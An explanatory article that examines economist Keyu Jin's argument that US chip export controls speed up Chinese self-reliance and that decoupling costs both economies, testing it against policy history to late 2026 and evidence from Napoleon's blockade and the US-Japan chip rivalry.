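# Keyu Jin on US chip export controls and technological decoupling from China

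## Keyu Jin and the US chip controls since 2022

Keyu Jin is a Chinese economist who studies international macroeconomics, mainly trade imbalances, capital flows and the Chinese economy. She was born in Beijing in 1982, went to high school in the United States and received her doctorate from Harvard in 2009. She then taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) until 2024. Western readers know her mostly for *The New China Playbook* (2023), which explains how China's mix of state and market works. Since 2022 she has argued that American restrictions on chips push China to make its own, and that the separation harms both economies.

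She is now professor of finance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), according to her profile at the HKUST Institute for Financial Research, *Keyu Jin*. She also chairs the institute's Center for Geoeconomics and lectures at Harvard and LSE as a visitor, according to the HKUST Business Review. Some bylines and introductions still give her affiliation as LSE. She sits on the boards of the luxury group Richemont and the Asian conglomerate Jardine Matheson. Her father, Jin Liqun, was once China's vice minister of finance.

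### Her writings and interviews on chips

Jin makes her case in newspaper essays and interviews written for a general public, not in academic papers. Six of them matter most.

| Date | Outlet | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Project Syndicate, which distributes essays to newspapers | "America Is Fueling Chinese Techno-Nationalism" |
| 27 October 2022 | The New York Times | "How China Is Fighting the Chip War With America" |
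| 16 May 2023 | TIME | "The U.S. Tech Industry Needs China" |
| January 2025 (repost) | China Academy, a website | Interview |
| April 2025 | Financial Times | Opinion article |
| August 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 477 | Long interview |

The idea behind them is older than the chip controls. Jin's list, *Opinion pieces*, includes two articles she wrote about tariffs, "What China Can Gain from Trump's Trade War" from September 2018 and a January 2019 Financial Times article that calls the trade war "a strategic gift for China".

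The latest interview found in which Jin discusses export controls is with Lex Fridman, who hosts a science and technology podcast (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Keyu Jin*). It is sixteen months old as of December 2026, and American policy has changed direction twice since. The latest text found of any kind is an April 2026 Project Syndicate essay, *Keyu Jin assesses China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, which is mainly about household consumption and does not discuss chip controls. Jin does write in it that an economy dependent on imported technology is "inherently exposed", and she names two companies as proof that China can overcome constraints on innovation: Huawei, the telecoms and electronics maker that also designs AI chips, and DeepSeek, the AI developer whose cheap model startled the industry in early 2025.

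### How the controls work

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules on chips. It can restrict specific buyers by adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American technology without a licence. It can also restrict a product by requiring a licence to sell it to any buyer in a given country.

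American law also applies to goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a factory in Taiwan is controlled if the factory made it with American machines or design software, which every advanced factory uses. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of American equipment.

The economics blogger Noah Smith distinguishes controls on AI chips from controls on the machines that make chips, though people often treat them as one. Controls on memory are now a third kind.

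**AI chips** are processors built to train or run AI models by performing an enormous number of simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of them, so the speed at which they exchange data matters as well as the speed of each chip. Under the first rules, of October 2022, a chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as the Washington think tank CSIS explained at the time in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. China could therefore still buy powerful processors meant to work alone, such as those in games consoles. Officials told sellers to expect refusal for chips that met both thresholds, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. It hit hard because Nvidia, the American market leader, then had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one broker's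 estimate, and most AI programmers wrote for Nvidia's own software platform, CUDA.

The chips provide compute, the total processing capacity available for training and running models. Feith, a supporter of the controls writing for the Hudson Institute, expects compute to decide the AI contest because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and because China already has the engineers and the electricity.

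**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that more data can move between them at once. A fast processor stands idle if data reaches it too slowly. This matters especially when a model is in use, because the processor has to read a large share of the model's stored numbers from memory for each new piece of an answer. Every leading AI chip needs HBM, so a Chinese company that can produce a good processor still cannot finish a good AI chip without it. When Washington put HBM under export controls in December 2024, two South Korean companies and one American one made nearly all of it. This made HBM a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others.

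**Chipmaking equipment** prints, etches and tests chips. The 2022 rules set a separate threshold for each kind of product. For logic chips, the kind that calculate, the limit was roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Intel began mass-producing a slightly better version of that generation in 2014, and China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, did so only in 2022. Buyers also depend on the supplier's engineers for repairs and spare parts, so a control can hurt a factory that already owns the equipment. The best-known machines are the extreme ultraviolet printers used for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. China does have several hundred older deep ultraviolet printers, and *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank that wants tighter rules, warns that Chinese firms are starting to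 make near-frontier chips with them.

The controls on chips and on equipment depend on each other. In September 2022, when only the ban on selling AI chips was public, critics objected that it would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had never been able to win from Nvidia, and the revenue to catch up. CSIS accepted this reasoning but answered that the October rules removed the other things a Chinese rival would need: American design software, foreign factories willing to make its chips, the machines to make them at home, and the American components for building such machines. Jin's argument starts from the same objection, and much of the dispute with her is over whether CSIS's answer has held up.

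### American policy from 2019 to December 2026

The first big target was Huawei, which the Trump administration put on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 the administration extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. CSIS judged that this devastated HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, and kept it out of the market for several years.

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration extended chip controls from individual Chinese companies to China as a whole. Nvidia responded with chips for China that calculated about as fast as before but exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits. In October 2023 the administration dropped the data-exchange test, which brought those chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker processor with plenty of fast memory, to fit the new limits. In December 2024 the administration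 added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and further limits on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost worldwide. The next administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, which was never enforced.

Under President Trump's second administration the line has moved back and forth:

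- In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, at an expected cost to Nvidia of billions of dollars (The Nightly, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*).
- Within about a month that summer it imposed and then lifted curbs on chip design software, which the Taipei Times (2025) took as a reminder of how exposed China was to foreign technology.
- In July it let H20 sales resume. Chinese designers had used the months of frozen shipments to bring out rival chips, as Geopolitechs reported in *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.
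- Beijing then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20, in effect a ban from the other side, according to Cao and Ji in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice*.
- In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, and new licensing terms opened the way in January 2026 (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

The most recent large step tightened the controls. Chinese companies needed a licence to have advanced American chips shipped to them, even abroad, but until November 2026 they could rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre in, for example, Malaysia. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

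*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. It makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign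 factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

It came at a tense moment. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. The H200 licences seem to still be in place, since *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, was still treating their withdrawal as hypothetical on 2 December. Washington now lets China buy one good AI chip under licence while it restricts the renting of better ones, and Rhodium's analysts expect the muddle to continue.

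### What Washington says the controls are for

The declared purpose of the November rule is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". BIS lists the uses it fears: more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the official term.) In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

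CSIS gave two reasons for restricting a Chinese online retailer's AI laboratory along with the army: China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, and narrower measures had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres bought them through shell companies and kept building leading machines with them.

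Members of Congress often give a second reason for the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If Chinese AI runs a year behind American AI, the controls may have protected that lead, but the Chinese military still has AI about as capable as America's was a year earlier. A judgment of the policy therefore depends a good deal on whether its aim is to preserve the lead or to keep the capability from the Chinese military.

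### Decoupling, de-risking and self-reliance

Decoupling is the separation of two economies' trade, investment and technology, in whole or in one sector. AI chips would be fully decoupled if Chinese data centres ran only on Chinese processors and American companies sold no AI chips in China.

De-risking is narrower than decoupling. A country reduces its dependence on a rival for the goods it judges critical and leaves other trade alone. For example, the United States might pay for a rare-earth magnet factory at home, so that China cannot cut off supplies to its carmakers, and keep importing Chinese furniture. The chip controls do not quite fit this description, since they limit what China can get from America without reducing America's dependence on China.

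Chinese leaders use "self-reliance" to mean making critical technology at home, without inputs that a foreign government could cut off. The Brussels think tank Bruegel notes that the current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits. China can pursue self-reliance without trading less. It can replace imported chips while selling more electric cars abroad than ever, and Bruegel's analysts say that export-led expansion is itself seen as a path to self-reliance.

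At a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin in June 2025, Jin called de-risking and decoupling an "absolute illusion" (World Economic Forum, *Day 3 at 'Summer Davos' 2025*). She granted that direct trade and investment between the United States and China might be separating, but said that indirectly the two countries were more embedded with each other than ever. An example would be a product assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts and sold in American shops. Her remark was about the two economies as a whole. In advanced chips, American rules still apply when the product passes through third countries, and Washington has been trying to close the indirect routes.

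## Jin's argument that restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jin thinks that each US restriction on chip supplies gives Chinese companies another reason to buy at home. She argues that while they could import the best chips in the world, none of them had a reason to spend tens of billions of dollars developing worse ones. As a result, she said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "the whole industry stalled for 20 years". In her October 2022 New York Times article, *How China Is Fighting the Chip War With America*, Jin put China's chip import bill at more than $400 billion for 2021. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*, the share of domestically made chips was as low as 4 percent even while China's phone and internet companies boomed.

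Jin's word "stalled" is too strong if it means that nobody tried, because the Chinese state was pursuing self-reliance for most of the 20 years she describes. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era Is a Bet on Disruptive Innovation* (2025) dates the turn towards self-reliance to 1999 and a faster push to 2018, when American pressure grew. Her description fits Chinese buyers better, since they kept importing chips.

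### Diverted demand

In her April 2025 Financial Times article, *If Trump is trying to suppress China, he's going about it all wrong*, Jin (2025) wrote that China consumes about a third of the world's chip supply and that sanctions "rerouted" this demand to Chinese suppliers. Her example is SMIC, which was reporting record revenues and reinvesting in research. In a China Academy interview that csloh (2025) reposted, she similarly said that domestic firms now earn more, are more capable, and have more room to invest in research.

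Revenue growth in China's chip industry is consistent with Jin's argument. Between 2018 and 2024, revenue rose 156 percent in chip design and 144 percent in chip manufacturing, according to Caixin Global. But state subsidies and global demand for chips also grew in those years, so the figures cannot show how much of the growth came from the restrictions.

The evidence is more direct for chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories used to avoid Chinese machines because they were worse, which would have made it harder to compete on quality. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that the factories would have stayed reluctant without American controls, and that the October 2022 rules opened the market to domestic toolmakers. The memory manufacturer CXMT, for instance, lost access to American equipment in January 2025 and has since become an important test customer for Chinese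 toolmakers. According to the article, half the machines in every new Chinese factory could be made in China by 2028, even without government support, which nobody in the industry would have thought possible in 2022.

Jin also argued in the Financial Times that if Trump really wanted to hold China back, he would encourage high-tech sales to China so that its own work on advanced components would stall.

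### Why a foreign ban works like protection

Economists call this the infant-industry argument, which goes back at least to Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List. A new industry has high costs partly because its workers lack practice, and they cannot get that practice because an experienced foreign rival undersells the industry. If a tariff keeps the rival out for some years, the workers may gain enough practice for the industry to survive once the tariff is gone. An export ban also keeps the rival out, and more completely than most tariffs would, even though the rival's own government imposes it.

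But a government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers would let them import the best machines, while Washington blocks the machines as well as the chips.

In an example with invented numbers, a Chinese chipmaker can process 10,000 wafers a year, each a silicon disc carrying 50 chips. Processing a wafer costs $10,000, and a working chip sells for $2,000. The yield is the share of chips that work. The firm spends a fifth of what is left after production costs on research. It can sell only 100,000 chips a year while better imports are available, but after a ban it can sell every working chip it makes.

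| Illustrative case | Yield | Chips sold | Revenue | Production cost | Research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80% | 100,000 | $200m | $25m | $35m |
| Ban on imported chips only | 80% | 400,000 | $800m | $100m | $140m |
| Ban on chips and equipment | 30% | 150,000 | $300m | $100m | $40m |

The chip ban alone quadruples the firm's research budget. Losing the equipment as well removes nearly all of that gain, and at a yield below 27.5 percent the firm would have less for research than it had before any controls. CSIS gave roughly this answer to critics of the chip ban in 2022.

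According to American Affairs, SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing Dutch deep ultraviolet lithography machines beyond what their makers intended, often with "low and inconsistent yields". Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) says the shortage of the best machines is unlikely to end soon, but it also describes a domestic supply chain developing because of the restrictions. The example leaves out that development, as well as subsidies, which can keep a factory with a very low yield in business for years.

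### Crisis innovation and the whole-nation system

Jin's second mechanism is "crisis innovation", her term for technical advances that people make because their firm or country is under threat. She told Fridman that when Washington cut off critical components, Chinese companies and the Chinese state "felt an existential crisis" and caught up faster than they would have otherwise. Her main examples are DeepSeek and Huawei.

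This argument is harder to test than the one about diverted demand. Hal Brands, a Johns Hopkins professor who supports the controls, points out in The Star's *The China trade deal can't go soft on chips* that DeepSeek's chief executive has named the chip ban as the company's biggest obstacle. Jin could accept that, since crisis innovation starts from an obstacle. But then almost any success under restrictions would support her argument, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. She did acknowledge "hyperbole" around the company.

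The threat also prompted the state to act. *Juguo tizhi*, the "whole-nation system", mobilises central, local and private resources for one strategic goal. China used it to win Olympic gold medals, and Jin compares its use for technology to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *Keyu Jin thinks the US should be careful what it wishes for*, a reprint of her February 2022 Project Syndicate essay, described a government "showering" technology firms with land, cash and contracts while Xi Jinping oversaw the effort himself. By October the Big Fund, a government-led chip investment vehicle, had channelled almost a trillion renminbi, then about $137 billion, of public and private money into the industry. One day after Biden's controls, Shenzhen drew up its own tax breaks, research subsidies and talent programmes for chip companies.

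Jin acknowledges that this is inefficient. In February 2022 she wrote that the system spends "without tallying the cost" and will "inevitably waste resources", and in October she called the state-led approach successful but "incredibly costly". She told Fridman that local officials had started electric-car ventures in 80 cities, and that much of the capital goes to companies that will fail. She still thinks the results have been positive on balance, because a new industry needs someone to build its whole supply chain at once. She believes the state should withdraw once real competition exists.

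Chips are a bad fit for this defence. Jin said in the same interview that the state's push works best in new fields where no country has an established lead, such as electric cars and solar panels. China's attempts at combustion engines came to nothing, and its earlier attempts at chips also failed. American Affairs reports that the third phase of the Big Fund, worth 344 billion renminbi ($47 billion), has paid out slowly because corruption scandals have made officials cautious. In the autumn of 2022 Beijing announced a revised approach that Jin thought was smarter. The state would fund long and uncertain projects, and companies would decide what to make.

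### How her view changed between 2022 and 2025

In October 2022, just after the Biden controls, Jin was fairly pessimistic about Chinese chips. She wrote that state money might save China from being "totally incapacitated", but would help less with advanced chips for consumer products, where makers have to compete on cost and volume. China "may be 10 years or more behind the United States" in those chips. The national effort might speed up convergence but was "unlikely to close the distance with a fast-moving train". She named talent and basic research as the weak points, and cited an industry estimate that China would be short of 300,000 chip experts by 2025.

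The same article also includes a much more optimistic forecast, that Chinese producers "are expected to meet about 70 percent" of the country's chip demand by 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024) reports the same figure as the official target in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing launched in 2015. Both forecasts can be right only if most of the demand is for chips well behind the most advanced ones.

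By January 2025 she was saying that it is "not possible to stall" a large country with so many engineers. In August she told Fridman that the catch-up had been "nothing short of remarkable" and that Huawei had come back "stronger than ever before". She said the controls had not been effective and "may have even backfired".

Jin believed in 2022, as she did later, that restrictions would speed China up, but she changed her estimate of how far that could take it. Most of the evidence she gave for the new estimate does not address the subject of the ten-year estimate, which was whether a Chinese factory could make advanced consumer chips cheaply and in volume. DeepSeek's success shows that the gap in AI models was smaller than many Americans thought, but it is weak evidence about chip manufacturing. Huawei is better evidence because it designs chips and was a direct target, but a company can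 recover at home without its chips matching the best ones abroad. Jin did not return to the ten-year figure in the interview.

### Does isolation help or hurt?

Between the two, Jin (2023) wrote in *The U.S. Tech Industry Needs China* that "any nation that chooses to develop its technologies in isolation" is likely to slow down. This seems to contradict her argument, made both before and after, that cutting China off would speed it up.

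The claims can both be true if they concern different tasks. A country that is catching up knows what it wants to make, because someone else already makes it. It needs practice, money and customers, and a ban can supply the customers. A country at the frontier does not know what will work next, and it gains much from foreign rivals, researchers and buyers. Jin drew a similar distinction when she told Fridman that the United States would lead "for some time" in breakthroughs, while China is better at making a technology cheap and spreading it through the economy. China is also not isolated in general, since it still sells to Europe and the developing world and the restrictions cover only some products.

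Accepting this answer weakens her conclusion, though. On this reading, a ban helps most when the target is far behind and making no progress. As China gets closer to the frontier, isolation should start to hurt it more, and the American frontier keeps advancing.

Greater self-reliance also does not necessarily mean progress. A country can raise its domestic share of chips to 100 percent by making do with worse chips than it could have imported. Diverted demand explains why the domestic share rises, but it does not follow that Chinese AI developers get more compute, or get it sooner, than if they had been free to buy from Nvidia. "Backfired" could mean that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, or that they left China with better technology than it would otherwise have had. The second claim is much stronger, and Jin's mechanism does not establish it.

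### Napoleon's blockade and the Portuguese navy

Jin says that blockades have rarely worked. Her favourite example is the Continental System, Napoleon's attempt from 1806 to shut British goods out of Europe. She wrote in the Financial Times that Britain responded by turning to Asia, Africa and the Americas and by mechanising, and that rising costs and wage pressure were "the catalysts for the steam engine, textile mills and naval power". She told Fridman that the blockade "indirectly led to Industrial Revolution in the UK".

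The blockade may have encouraged Britain's advances in steam power, spinning and naval strength, but it cannot have started them, because they began before it. James Watt's steam engines were already running in the 1770s. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015), an economic historian's study of the blockade, cites an estimate of 18,000 spinning jennies in Britain in 1790, against 900 in France, and notes that by 1800 the British navy had twice as many warships as the French.

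Jin's claim about trade is better supported. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a third of their peak, while exports to the Mediterranean quadrupled. But Napoleon was trying to deprive Britain of customers, so his blockade is a better analogy for tariffs on Chinese goods (the main subject of that article) than for a ban on selling chips to China.

Her other example is even weaker. She told the China Academy that a Spanish blockade in the 16th century led Portugal to build "an entire navy force", but did not say which blockade she meant. A blockade seems unlikely to have created Portugal's naval power, since Portuguese ships had already reached India by 1498 and the king of Spain was also king of Portugal from 1580.

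### The French cotton mills

France is a much better example for Jin's argument than Britain, the exporter that was losing its customers. Like China today, France was an importer losing its supplier.

Before the wars, France had struggled to copy British cotton spinning. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, an export control on equipment and know-how. French officials sent industrial spies and paid English mechanics to move to France, but the new French mills could not compete with British yarn. Just before the blockade, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

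Juhász made use of the blockade's uneven enforcement. Napoleon controlled the northern coast fairly well, but large quantities of British goods entered through Gibraltar, Malta and, after the Spanish revolt of 1808, overland from Spain. British yarn therefore became much more expensive to deliver in northern France but only somewhat more expensive in the south, for military reasons unrelated to cotton. She reconstructed the routes from a shipping newspaper, calculated how much longer the cheapest open route from London to each French department had become, and compared that with handwritten official counts of spindles from 1803 and 1812.

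Spinning capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where the route from London had lengthened most. In the far south, mills went bankrupt. Wool and leather, which France and Britain traded less, showed no such pattern, so it did not reflect a general boom in the north. Each extra spindle that a department owed to the blockade in 1812 was associated with about three more in 1840. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018), found higher industrial output per person in the protected regions up to the second half of the century, but not later.

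This shows the effect of diverted demand almost in isolation, because there was no whole-nation programme for cotton. Napoleon disliked the industry because it depended on imported raw material. He taxed raw cotton heavily and in 1810 offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax instead. Northern mills grew anyway, because their customers could no longer get cheap British yarn, and they did so while Britain was still refusing to sell them machines. Jin worries about the same combination in chips.

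The parallel does not hold for the machines. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and French mechanics could build one. Only ASML can build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Juhász also found that the more protected departments added capacity with the types of machine they already had, rather than shifting towards newer ones. That is encouraging for a country that wants many ordinary chips, but less so for one that needs the most advanced. Because she compares parts of France with each other, her results don't show whether the blockade helped France as a whole gain on Britain.

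In Tyler Smith's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), a summary for the American Economic Association, she said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". She added that countries may now catch up without protection, because multinational companies move technology and people between countries far more easily than in 1806. The chip controls are partly meant to stop that movement.

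### Made in China 2025 came first

Brands objects that Beijing announced its plan to dominate advanced industries years before Washington "got serious about export controls", so the controls cannot have caused the drive for self-reliance. He thinks a party-state like China's would seek technological primacy without American encouragement.

He is right about the order of events, and Jin's own 2022 article mentions the plan. If she means that American policy created China's ambition, she is wrong. But she could reasonably reply that the state already had the ambition, while companies had no demand for Chinese chips and machines. Beijing could set targets and hand out money, but a phone maker competing with Apple still wanted the best chip, and a factory still wanted the best machine. Jin told Fridman that Chinese chips improved dramatically "thanks to Biden, thanks to Trump" after earlier efforts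 had failed. American Affairs makes the same point about machines, disputing the idea that China had always pursued self-reliance aggressively in this industry.

Beijing could perhaps have forced companies to buy Chinese technology before 2018. But that would have made them less competitive against rivals with free access to American technology, so they had good reason to resist. Once Washington cut off the companies' own access to American technology, they gave up much less by buying Chinese.

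This reply supports the claim that the controls accelerated China's push for self-reliance, not that they caused it. Analysts who don't share Jin's sympathies agree. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive, and the German broadcaster DW describes the effect similarly.

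*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that strict controls would now add little to China's push for self-reliance, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off its access to chips at any time and will keep subsidising its chipmakers whatever the current rules are. If so, the threat of a cutoff has already caused most of the acceleration, and relaxing the controls would not undo it. Demand could still shift back to American chips, since a company that can buy an Nvidia H200 has less reason to buy a Huawei Ascend, unless Beijing discourages the purchase as it did with the H20.

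## Jin's argument that decoupling costs both economies

Jin also argues that decoupling hurts both economies, and would do so even if the controls did hold Chinese chipmakers back. In her view, American companies lose customers and strong rivals that push them to improve, and Washington loses influence over Beijing. China wastes money building what it could have bought, and foreign investors leave. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she called it "an illusion" that Americans or Chinese would be better off in a more fragmented world.

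Jin rarely quantifies these costs. The main exception is her October 2022 New York Times article, in which she wrote that American chip companies earned 30 percent of their revenue from sales to China.

### Lost sales

The 30 percent is a ceiling because the controls never covered most chips. American companies can still sell most Chinese manufacturers the ordinary chips that go into phones, cars and washing machines. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to China could cost American companies 37 percent of their revenue, according to Beijing Review (2022), a Chinese state magazine. No such ban followed, and in August 2022 Nvidia warned of up to $400 million in lost sales, about 1.5 percent of its annual revenue at the time.

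Nvidia reported sales to China, including Hong Kong, of $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of its revenue fell from 26 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia would presumably have sold more without the controls, but for more than two years it protected its Chinese business by designing weaker chips that the rules allowed. The restriction on the H20 chip in April 2025 hurt more, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

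Some banned sales took place anyway, through smugglers and middlemen. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. These sales were a failure of enforcement, and they don't count as lost sales because Nvidia was paid for the chips.

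The shortage of AI chips has reduced the cost further. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that its processors for cloud data centres had sold out, and supply stayed tight in 2026. Suppose a company can make 100 chips and has buyers for 130, including 20 for China. If it loses the Chinese buyers, it still has orders for 110 and sells all 100. If demand later falls to 90, still including 20 for China, the ban cuts its sales from 90 to 70. Jin's point about lost sales is therefore weak for AI chips while the boom lasts, but would become much stronger in a slump.

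The argument is already stronger for companies that sell chipmaking equipment. A Chinese factory that has rebuilt its production line around Chinese machines has little reason to switch back, even if Washington lifts the export controls.

The best evidence for Jin on this point covers many companies, not just Nvidia. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American companies. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones Washington had not targeted. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced this business at home or in friendly countries. Together, the suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.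 The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all future losses, not an annual loss. It also doesn't measure the controls' value to American security, which is the reason their supporters give for accepting the cost.

Asked about competition with China in an interview in China-US Focus Digest's *Change and Progress* (2023), Jin brought up "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. She said it "might work" but must not "corrode into the broader economic segments". The New York Fed results suggest that the controls did affect wider business, since companies gave up sales to untargeted customers that were still legal. Asia Society also describes the yard as having widened to include biotechnology and green technology as well as chips.

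Jin was more accommodating there than in Tianjin in 2025, where she dismissed both de-risking and decoupling. The two remarks are consistent if she could accept narrow controls but doubts they would stay narrow.

### China's costs

Jin admits that the whole-nation system is wasteful, and that waste is part of what decoupling costs China. In her February 2022 essay, reprinted in The Japan Times (2022), she wrote that subsidies for innovation would total billions of dollars, "maybe trillions". The plans included 100 new technology centres and 100 more high-tech industrial parks. She thought China's leaders would accept the waste in exchange for a few big successes.

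Much of the cost comes from duplication. Jin told Fridman that Beijing promotes local officials partly for the technology companies they nurture, so each local government wants its own national champion, including in semiconductors. Some of this duplication would happen even without American controls. Local officials also built far too many electric-car companies, although no foreign government had restricted China's supply of cars. The narrower cost of decoupling itself is that China has to pay to develop chips and machines that already exist abroad.

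Chinese companies have also lost foreign customers. Jin's New York Times article mentions Yangtze Memory, a state-owned manufacturer that was on track to supply parts for Apple's iPhones before the embargo. The company would have earned revenue from such a contract and benefited from having to meet Apple's standards.

The withdrawal of foreign capital is harder to assess. Jin told Fridman that foreign investors were leaving, "especially the US venture funding". Some of this results directly from American policy, because Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies since January 2025. But she listed the withdrawal alongside weak consumption, trade wars and low confidence. She gave no figure for how much of it decoupling caused, and an investor might have left because of the property crash alone.

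In the 2023 interview, Jin was most worried about a gradual weakening of global supply chains, which raises companies' costs and the prices households pay. She does accept that governments benefit from making security-critical goods at home. She told Fridman that doing so is "not efficient" but is "so-called strategically safer".

### The comparison with Japan

Jin mainly uses the example of Japan to argue that America benefits from a strong rival. In TIME, Jin described how Japanese chipmakers began to overtake American ones in the late 1970s. Congress responded in 1980 with the Stevenson-Wydler Act, which encouraged national laboratories to work with industry, and the Bayh-Dole Act, which gave universities a reason to patent and license their discoveries. American chip companies learned from Japanese manufacturing and concentrated on fewer products. By the mid-1990s they had 72 percent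 of the world market for "micro components", a category that includes processors.

She credits the reforms with the web, digital cameras and smartphones, all of which she traces to laboratories. The first two are poor examples, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a European laboratory near Geneva, and a Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, five years before the reforms.

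The United States also used trade policy against Japan. Jin mentions 100 percent tariffs, patent suits and "voluntary export controls", by which she seems to mean limits that Japan placed on its own sales to America. She leaves out the 1986 semiconductor agreement, in which Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign suppliers. President Reagan imposed the tariffs in 1987 because he judged that Japan had not kept the agreement. South Korean companies then undercut the Japanese in memory chips. All of this makes it hard to say how much of the American recovery came from better innovation policy.

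The larger difference is that Japan was an ally that hosted American troops. Washington wanted Japanese companies to sell less in America and buy more American goods, but it did not try to keep them from getting advanced chipmaking machines. Japan's success was a problem for American companies, but Washington did not have to worry that Japan would use better chips against American forces. The comparison works better for Chinese electric cars and solar panels, which Jin also discusses in TIME, than for AI chips.

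It is also hard to reconcile with her view that the controls made Huawei stronger. If they did, American companies will face more competition from Huawei, at least outside China, and the Japanese precedent suggests that should be good for them. Jin could answer that American companies still lose the experience of competing inside China. Foreign companies have told her that the Chinese market is "the ultimate fitness ground", because rivals there are fierce and products change fast.

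### How to slow China down, according to Jin

*To slow China's tech advances, Trump should keep its factories addicted* (Ma, 2025) quotes Jin's April 2025 advice in the Financial Times, published just after Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. If Trump wanted to curb Chinese technology, she wrote, he would both encourage high-tech sales to China and keep tariffs low on most Chinese exports, "locking the country into low-margin basic manufacturing". She concluded that he "should not fear a comfortable China; he should fear a constrained one".

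Jin wrote this as a conditional, although Ma's headline says that Trump "should" do it. Nothing else Jin has written suggests that she wants China to stay poor and dependent. Her argument is better read as showing that the policy is self-defeating. She assumes Washington's goal and concludes that the way to achieve it is the opposite of what Washington was doing.

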